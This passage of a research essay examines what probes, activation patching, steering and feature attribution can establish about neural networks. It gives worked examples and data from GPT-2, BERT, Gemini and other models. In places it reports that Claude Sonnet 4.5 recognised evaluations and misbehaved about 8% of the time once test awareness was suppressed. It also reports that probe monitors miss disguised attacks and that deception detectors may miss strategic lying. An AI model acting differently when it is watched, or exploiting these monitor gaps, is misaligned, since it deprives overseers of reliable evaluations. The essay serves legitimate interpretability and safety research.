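This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which allows for rare exceptions. No experiment could verify that a system is one of these exceptions, but nobody needs one here, because people wrote the program and can see from the code that it is deterministic.

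The interventional level, on the other hand, never collapses to the observational one, even in a deterministic system. To see why, change one equation in the small network so that h<sub>2</sub> depends on h<sub>1</sub> and not directly on x:

- h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, h<sub>1</sub> − 1)

This serial network has the same activations and output as the original parallel network on every possible input, so recording activations cannot distinguish them, and a probe would have identical accuracy on both. But setting h<sub>1</sub> to 1 at x = 3 produces different outputs. The parallel network gives 0, while in the serial network the change also makes h<sub>2</sub> fall to 0, and the output is 2.

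"Observational data" here means records of inputs, activations and outputs. A researcher can tell networks apart by reading their weights, without running any experiment, but the weights are the structural equations, not observational data. The view that a network is its own structural model therefore does not support causal claims based on probes alone. Its proponents dispute only the boundary between the interventional and counterfactual levels of the causal hierarchy.

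### Natural direct and indirect effects

One family of counterfactual quantities shows how much difference rerunning makes. Pearl defined them in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), using the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The problem is to determine how much of the drug's effect is direct and how much comes through the aspirin.

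An experimenter could give everyone the same dose of aspirin and compare outcomes between patients who get the drug and patients who don't. Pearl calls this difference a *controlled* direct effect, and a trial that randomises both the drug and the aspirin can measure it. But the effect may depend on the aspirin dose, and outside the trial patients choose their own doses.

The *natural* effects leave each patient's own habits in place. For a given patient, let Y(t, z) be the outcome with treatment t (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and aspirin dose z, and let Z(t) be the dose the patient would take under treatment t. Then:

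- the total effect is Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0));
- the natural direct effect is Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)), the effect of the drug if the patient kept to the dose they would take without it;
- the natural indirect effect is Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)), the effect of going without the drug but taking the aspirin it would have led to.

A cause can have a controlled direct effect but no natural direct effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured at the amount of aspirin the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

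The natural effects are nested counterfactuals, since the dose in Y(1, Z(0)) is itself hypothetical. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such terms "cross-world" because they combine a world in which the patient is treated with one in which the same patient is not. No trial can produce that combination, because the experimenter would have to know what dose a treated patient would have taken untreated, and a patient who has been through one condition is no longer available for the other. Pearl notes that this would require testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible.

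Trials can supply the average natural effects if we also assume that, among patients with the same background characteristics, how a patient would respond to each combination of drug and aspirin is independent of how much aspirin that patient would take. In the simplest case, the natural direct effect is then an average of the controlled direct effects at each aspirin dose, weighted by how common that dose is among untreated patients. The trial cannot check the independence assumption because it concerns two facts that nobody observes together in one patient.

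For a network, two ordinary runs supply all the values, and a patched run combines them. Suppose x changes from 3 to 1 in the parallel network, with h<sub>2</sub> as the mediator, like the aspirin. The total effect is 2 − 4 = −2. For the direct effect, the input changes but h<sub>2</sub> keeps its old value of 2, so the output is 0 and the effect is −4. For the indirect effect, the input stays at 3 but h<sub>2</sub> takes its new value of 0, so the output is 6 and the effect is +2. Both patched runs appear in the table.

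The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because y is a weighted sum of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. If y were h<sub>1</sub> × h<sub>2</sub>, the total effect would be −6, but the direct effect would be −4 and the indirect effect −6. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. In the product example, the indirect effect of going from 1 back to 3 is +2, so the total effect is −4 − 2 = −6.

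Pearl also defines effects that travel along one chosen chain of causes, and these are even harder to estimate from data on people. Some are not identifiable even if no hidden factor affects two variables at once. Pearl's definition feeds each function a mixture of old and new inputs, which a programmer can do directly with a network. Interpretability researchers call a version of this *path patching*.

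### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought natural effects into research on language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They argued that the obstacle Pearl described does not exist for networks, because "we can manufacture outputs from the model under any conceivable interventions". A later survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), credits Vig and colleagues with popularising causal methods in interpretability.

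Vig and colleagues wanted to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

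Each neuron or attention head can serve as a mediator. The experiment measured a component's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt but giving that one component the value it has when the prompt says "man". It measured the direct effect by changing the prompt to "man" but keeping the component at its "nurse" value.

Across three datasets, they found that relatively few components carried most of the effect, and that some components amplified each other. Larger models showed larger effects. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear model. They found similar patterns in two other models that predict the next word and, to a lesser extent, in three that fill in masked words.

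Each patched run on a single prompt was a cross-world counterfactual, which no trial on people can produce. The main results, however, were averages over many prompts. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) defines the natural indirect effect in these experiments as an average over a dataset.

### What has to stay fixed

Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual requires a model specifying what is held fixed. This could mean two things.

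If the requirement refers to outside influences, a rerun meets it. Their own appendix defines a counterfactual output as the one the intervention would have produced "while holding all other external factors fixed". Without sampling, the only such factor is the prompt, which is the same in both the original and patched runs. By that definition, patching the layer-5 activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower run yields a counterfactual output.

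If it means the other activations, the requirement is reasonable but not an obstacle. In the serial network at x = 3, if h<sub>1</sub> had been 1, the output would have been 2 if h<sub>2</sub> recomputes and 0 if h<sub>2</sub> stays at its original value of 2. These answer two different counterfactual questions. Pearl's procedure lets everything downstream recompute unless the question says otherwise, so the default answer is 2. A researcher who doesn't say which they did leaves the claim ambiguous, and Joshi and colleagues are right to object to that.

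Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compare recomputing activations and holding them fixed to Pearl's total and controlled direct effects. They also raise a problem that matters more in practice. Determining every counterfactual requires the results of all possible experiments, including those that change several activations at once, but most patching studies change one component at a time.

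Suppose component A feeds component B. Patching A lets B recompute, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows how much B would contribute once A has changed. The output could depend on a term that is zero unless both A has changed and B differs from the value A would give it. Patching one component at a time would never reveal it.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much patching one component at a time leaves undetermined when idealised components are connected by linear functions. If the output is a cubic polynomial in the values of two components, the polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching each component separately imposes only seven independent constraints on them, so three of the ten dimensions (30%) remain undetermined. With five components, 40 of the 56 dimensions (71.4%) remain undetermined.

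The solution is to run the missing experiments. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 that completes a sentence with the right name, and Kadu and colleagues ran such experiments on two of its connected attention heads. They changed the earlier head and measured how much this altered the effect of the later one, which copies the name. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its criteria in all eight sentence templates. They call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads is unresolved. Still, two extra interventions were enough to address the open question of what happens when both heads change together.

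Joshi and colleagues also want abduction to recover latent variables beyond the recorded activations. The network's equations contain no such variables, so this requirement makes more sense if the variables are concepts. Their paper draws on causal representation learning, a field that usually assumes that human-interpretable variables generated the data and tries to recover these variables, which the network's weights do not contain.

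### Where the dispute is about words

A patch on a specific prompt can be called interventional or counterfactual, and the choice is mostly a matter of vocabulary. The patch is an intervention because someone overwrites a variable. It also answers a counterfactual question about that activation because it uses the prompt from the original run. The two labels conflict only for systems in which nobody can overwrite a variable and rerun the original case at the same time.

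Published usage is therefore muddled. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component for a single input x as the difference between the normal output and the output under do(z = z<sub>2</sub>). They use the do-operator, the notation of the interventional level, but call the procedure a "counterfactual intervention". Aaron Mueller, the survey's first author, is also the second author of the paper by Joshi and colleagues, which objects to this usage.

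Bleher treats the network as a structural causal model. His "coherent counterfactual ablations" change the input until the chosen neurons are inactive. He does this rather than overwrite activations because overwriting can put the network in a state that no input would produce. He describes the method as abduction, action and prediction, but it differs from Pearl's version, which holds the exogenous variable fixed.

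The two procedures give different answers. In the parallel network at x = 3, overwriting h<sub>2</sub> with zero gives y = 6. Lowering the input until h<sub>2</sub> reaches zero takes x down to 1, where h<sub>1</sub> has also fallen and y = 2. Overwriting gives the output that would have resulted if only h<sub>2</sub> had been different, while lowering the input gives the output that would have resulted if a different input had made h<sub>2</sub> zero. Either can be worth knowing, but a paper that reports "the counterfactual effect of h<sub>2</sub>" has to specify which one it reports.

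### Averages reported as single cases

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues are right that an average over prompts does not establish what caused the output in a single run, and the view that a network is its own structural model gives no reason to doubt this.

If the patch that lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 60% was tested on 100 prompts, between 30 and 40 of them must have switched from refusal to compliance, and up to 10 may have switched the other way. Ibeling and Icard use the term *probability of necessity and sufficiency* for the share of cases that have one outcome when the cause is present and the other when it is absent. They prove that experiments on a population almost never determine this quantity, among others. With the network, however, a researcher can count the switches in the log.

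Asiaee treats patching scores as averages over stated distributions of prompts and interventions. A typical score is the fraction of normal behaviour that a patch restores, where 0 means none and 1 means all. Asiaee clips scores to this range, so a patch that moves the output further from normal behaviour on some prompt scores 0 there, the same as a patch that does nothing. The average therefore doesn't show how much a patch's effect varies or whether it sometimes makes the output worse.

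Collecting more data makes the average more precise. By a standard formula that Asiaee uses, 738 randomly chosen tests are enough to estimate the average score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But the effect on a particular prompt could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

This also answers an open question from Joshi and colleagues' research agenda, whether anyone can construct tasks on which the interventional and counterfactual answers provably diverge. Setting h<sub>2</sub> to zero is such a task if the interventional answer is the average, +1, and the counterfactual answers are +2 and 0. Ibeling and Icard's result implies that the two cannot diverge on one fixed input.

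### Concepts are not variables in the equations

Researchers also disagree about how much can be learned from knowing a network's equations. The equations contain activations and weights, but no variable for "the right city", "honesty" or "the user is asking for something harmful". Asking what the model would have said if it had believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome therefore doesn't yet specify an intervention, because it leaves open which activations or weights to change.

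The small network has the same problem. Consider the concept "x is greater than 1". On every ordinary run it is true exactly when h<sub>2</sub> is above 0, and also exactly when h<sub>1</sub> is above 1. At x = 3 the concept is true. What would the parallel network have produced had it "taken x to be no greater than 1"? There are at least three ways to carry this out:

- set h<sub>2</sub> to 0, which gives y = 6;
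- set h<sub>1</sub> to 1, which gives y = 0;
- do both, which gives y = 2.

All three use the correct equations and the same input, and each gives the correct answer for the activations it changes. The equations do not determine which answer applies to the concept. To decide that, someone has to specify which activations represent the concept and which of their values count as true and false.

The patch from the Colosseum prompt likewise shows what the model would have answered if the activation at layer 5 had been different. The patch may have replaced information about the city, the country, the type of building and its age all at once, so calling the result "what the model would have said if it had thought of Rome" adds a claim the experiment did not test.

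Geiger and colleagues accept this, although they insist that the low-level causal facts are already known. They treat those facts as the starting point for interpretability, because a list of weights does not explain to a person why the model behaves as it does. To determine when a simple algorithm over human concepts faithfully describes the network, they use a second causal model and an explicit rule that translates the network's activations into that model's variables.

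## What reading activations shows, and whether prediction is enough

Both sides of the debate over patching agree that a probe's accuracy cannot show which information a network uses. Google still runs probes on live traffic to its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a probe's accuracy measures and whether detecting these requests requires more than good prediction.

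### What a linear probe measures

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as statements marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The researcher runs the model on each text and saves the activation h at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. A standard function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as h moves along it.

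The probe's accuracy on new texts estimates how often a rule of this simple form can recover the label from the activation on similar texts. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A tiny network shows how a property can be perfectly readable and still make no difference. It has two inputs that describe a product review: a is 1 if the review is positive, and b is 1 if it ends with an exclamation mark. The network copies both and then outputs only the first:

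- h<sub>1</sub> = a
- h<sub>2</sub> = b
- y = h<sub>1</sub>

Suppose a and b each equal 1 in 50% of reviews and have the same value in 90% of reviews. A probe on h<sub>2</sub> detects exclamation marks with 100% accuracy, and h<sub>2</sub> also predicts the output, since P(y = 1 | h<sub>2</sub> = 1) = 0.9. But h<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the output, so setting it to 0 or 1 leaves P(y = 1) at 0.5.

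### Is the accuracy due to the activations or to the probe?

Early critics of probing had a more basic worry, that a powerful enough probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be number 17. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

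| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe predicts meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

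Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

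According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is right if "encodes" means "carries information about". The probe for exclamation marks has nothing to memorise, yet it detects information that does not affect the output.

### Removing what the probe reads

One can test whether a model uses a property by deleting the property from its activations and seeing how its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. Deleting one probe's directions is not enough, because a second probe may find the same information in other directions. They therefore trained a probe, deleted its directions, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably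 better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the stripped activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. It is this high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
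|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can detect phrase boundaries accurately from BERT's activations, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. This is a real example of the exclamation mark problem, at least for the last step of the computation. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the end.

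Other parts of the table are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions for grammatical relations leaves only 30, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. But they compare raw accuracy, which puts named entities first at 93.5% even though guessing already gets 86.1%. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats guessing gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy, though six properties are too few to settle whether probe results track importance. The result for phrase boundaries is still enough to show that a probe can read a property from a model's activations without the model using it.

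Many later studies delete only the one direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is a poor test, using the example of an activation that stores a property z twice, h = (z, z). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves the second intact. An output that depends entirely on z may then be unaffected because it uses the second copy, or it may collapse even though z is still available.

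Both patterns appeared in small networks that Jiang trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, deleting the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by almost a third, but a newly trained probe still predicted the property perfectly. When Jiang repeated the deletion until no linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size. Some of these representations had appeared unused when Jiang deleted only a single direction.

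### Directions for reading and directions for steering

A model may use a property and still respond poorly to steering along the probe's direction. Suppose that h<sub>1</sub> = c + n and h<sub>2</sub> = n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe computes h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>, which cancels the noise and leaves c. Texts with and without the concept differ on average only in h<sub>1</sub>, but steering along the probe's direction also changes h<sub>2</sub>.

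If the output depends only on h<sub>1</sub>, a push of length 1 along the mean difference raises h<sub>1</sub> by 1. The same push along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71, because part of the push lowers h<sub>2</sub>. If later layers instead compute h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>, the probe's direction works better, raising that quantity by 1.41 compared with 1 for the mean difference. So the best steering direction depends on how later layers use the activation, and the probe's training data contain no information about that.

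Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions running from a noise-cancelling probe to the mean difference in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They steered with each direction at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99–111%), although other directions in the series steered better still.

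Removing the parts of a probe that have little effect on the model can make the probe better at steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes for 50 concepts to directions that strongly affect behaviour. The median steering effect rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Readability does predict steering in some studies. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models between a concept's "linear accessibility" and how well it can be steered. Accessibility is high when the concept's direction lines up with the model's output layer, so this measure already includes information about how the model uses the activation. That probably explains much of the correlation.

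*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that probe scores and ablation results partly agree in models that change their answers. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that a probe's score must be well above statistical significance before its direction affects behaviour. Three directions are weak evidence for a threshold, and by Jiang's argument the two null results do not show that those models ignore the information.

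In medical question answering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that decodes the truth perfectly, but small pushes along a fitted direction produced no consistent response in two sets of trials. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) applies the same kind of push at different stages of training and finds that representations become readable before pushing on them has an effect.

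A model's output may depend on only some of the features that a probe uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. Of the 16 features that the probe weighted most, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, against 6% for features that only the probe weighted and 1% for random ones. The contrast was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Selecting the shared features for their influence on the output also produced part of the contrast.

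### Feature attribution

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income, contributed to an output. Four are common:

- The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed.
- *LIME* runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.
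- *Integrated Gradients* moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in that feature.
- *SHAP* starts from baseline values, often taken from the training data, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's attribution is the average change in the output when it switches, over all possible orders.

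LIME and SHAP alter the input and rerun the model, and a gradient is the effect of a very small alteration. These methods are therefore interventions, unlike probes, even though they don't edit activations directly. The distinction between observing and intervening hardly matters for the input as a whole, because nothing inside the network causes the input. The same input leads to the same output whether researchers observe it or choose it.

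For single features, the distinction between association and the effect of an intervention does matter, and SHAP has a version that measures each. Take a review with a = 1 and b = 1 in the network that ignores exclamation marks. The version that measures association fills in the features it has not yet switched, using reviews that match on the features it has switched. Once b is 1, a is probably 1 too, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This gives the exclamation mark an attribution of 0.2, the average of 0.4 when b switches first and 0 when it switches second. The version that measures the effect of an intervention fills in each feature independently and gives the exclamation mark 0.

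An interventional method can still measure the wrong thing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP have both properties.

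Suppose someone wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. By the theorem, for any two possible responses, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with each response, and the two models have the same attribution for that feature. So no test based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such test, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct negatives and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct positives.

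One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

- Model C: f(x) = x
- Model D: f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Models C and D both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises C's output and lowers D's. The attribution correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. A bank customer who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help needs the gradient instead, which is +1 for C and −1 for D.

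The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then running the model many times with the feature changed.

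### The case for prediction alone

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, takes that practical attitude much further. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features, but could not say how much a given improvement in this score mattered. It now judges methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models chosen so that success would count as progress towards a real goal, such as evaluating future models reliably.

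Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders. Nobody had a detailed account of how Sonnet recognises tests, and the team thought the work didn't require one.

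The causal hierarchy supports this view for monitoring and for some uses of steering. A monitor has to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, given the activations it produces. That is an observational question, and a probe provides the estimate directly. The probe doesn't need to identify a cause, just as a barometer is useful even though moving its needle does not change the weather. Similarly, someone who uses a steering vector only to change behaviour just needs evidence that it does so reliably. That evidence is interventional, and experiments provide it.

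### Probes on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the request. Because harmful requests are rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting the alarm threshold.

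The table compares four of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the judge. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For the rewritten attacks, another Gemini model disguised a harmful request as part of a story.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary requests | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
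|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

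A linear probe that detects 86% of short attacks misses nearly all of them in very long prompts. This happens because the probe averages over all the tokens in a prompt, and a request of 100 tokens makes up only about 0.01% of the average in a prompt of 900,000. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues got a similar improvement from short training prompts by scoring every window of ten tokens and keeping the highest score.

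Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini. When it passed on about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

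### When success on a test carries over

In reply to the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task carries over to other situations only if the task rules out explanations for the success that would not hold there. On a careless test, for example, a probe for technical vocabulary might score as well as a probe for attacks. This resembles the problem they warn about in which a method learns topic instead of sentiment.

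Their example is the sparse-autoencoder probe, which classifies texts using a few of the autoencoder's features. Nanda's team had predicted that such probes would work better on new kinds of text because people can interpret the features, but later reported that this was largely false. Joshi and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, for the same failure, and attribute it to training data that did not determine which features should generalise. Using interpretable features did not make the probes robust, which is some evidence against the hope that understanding alone will bring robustness.

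The reply is correct, but answering it does not always require a claim about mechanism. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested their probes on harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A probe that only detected talk of hacking would flag most of these. The window-based attention probe flagged 6.7%, which largely rules out that explanation. This evidence is still purely observational, but it comes from better-chosen texts. Testing on long prompts, which required no theory of Gemini's internals, also revealed the averaging probe's failure.

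Joshi and colleagues accept that some tasks need less than others. In their view, a classifier needs activations only up to an invertible linear transformation, because a new linear probe can undo it. Steering requires finding the right group of directions for a concept, and editing a single fact requires isolating individual variables.

Prediction is still enough for monitoring known kinds of misuse, provided the operator measures errors on the traffic the monitor will face and keeps measuring as that traffic changes. The measured error rates apply only to the kinds of traffic tested. A 3% miss rate on long prompts doesn't show how often a probe will miss attacks disguised in a new way, and the same probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks.

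Someone who wants fewer wrong answers can likewise judge a steering vector by its measured effects, without knowing what it represents. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for random pushes with the same side effects. Refusals also rose by 1 to 7 points on questions the models had answered correctly. The method had little effect on wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, where refusals rose by only 2 to 5 points.

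The case for relying on a detector of deception in future models is much weaker. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives strategically. Developers can add harder examples, but they may have no labelled cases of the deception that worries them most. A negative result from such a detector is therefore poor evidence that a model is honest.

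The Sonnet experiment shows that the vector changes behaviour. But Anthropic wanted to know how Sonnet would behave if it did not suspect a test, and the 8% figure measures that only if the vector removed the suspicion without independently making the model behave worse. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Doing so requires knowing what else the intervention changed.

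## Whether changing an activation reveals the normal computation

An intervention can test whether an activation affects the output, which a probe cannot do. But "the effect of this component" is not yet a definite quantity, because P(Y | do(X = x)) depends on the value x that the researcher puts in. Take the small parallel network again, with y = 2h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>. At x = 3, h<sub>2</sub> is 2 and the output is 4. A researcher could replace h<sub>2</sub> with:

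- zero, which gives 6, an effect of +2;
- its average over the inputs 1 and 3, which is 1 and gives 5, an effect of +1;
- its value from the run at x = 4, which is 3 and gives 3, an effect of −1.

All of these effects are correct, and they don't even agree on whether h<sub>2</sub> raises or lowers the output.

### What a researcher has to choose

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher makes when changing activations: which replacement value to use, how finely to divide the model, whether to change a component's output everywhere or only along one connection, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the normal signal, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

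Replacing an activation with zeros or random noise can push a model far from its usual operation. Using an average or a donor value (one saved from a run on another prompt) is milder, because it removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts are in English, for example, neither of these replacements removes the information that the text is English.

The choice of prompts therefore partly determines what a patching experiment tests. In the GPT-2 task where "Mary" is the right completion, one possible donor prompt mentions Mary and John in the opposite order, and another uses three unrelated names. Patching from the first shows how the model uses the order of the names, while patching from the second also removes information about who the people are.

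The result can also depend on which run the activation is copied into. Researchers usually call the ordinary prompt "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Suppose that y = h<sub>1</sub> × h<sub>2</sub>, and that both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Copying either corrupted value into the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0, so each activation looks indispensable. But copying just one clean value into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, which makes that activation look useless.

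The last choice is how to measure the output. Many studies report a normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt about the Space Needle. Adding noise to the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. Suppose restoring one activation then raised it to 0.1. The recovery would be (0.1 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.11. If the researcher measured log-odds instead, the recovery would be 0.50.

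Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1. In the parallel network, let x = 3 be the clean input and x = 1 the corrupted one, with outputs of 4 and 2. Restoring h<sub>1</sub> gives an output of 6 and a recovery of 2, while restoring h<sub>2</sub> gives an output of 0 and a recovery of −1.

### States that no input produces

After that last patch, h<sub>1</sub> is 1 and h<sub>2</sub> is 2, a pair that no input produces. Later parts of a network may respond to such a combination in ways they never do in ordinary use. If they do, the result reveals little about the unpatched run.

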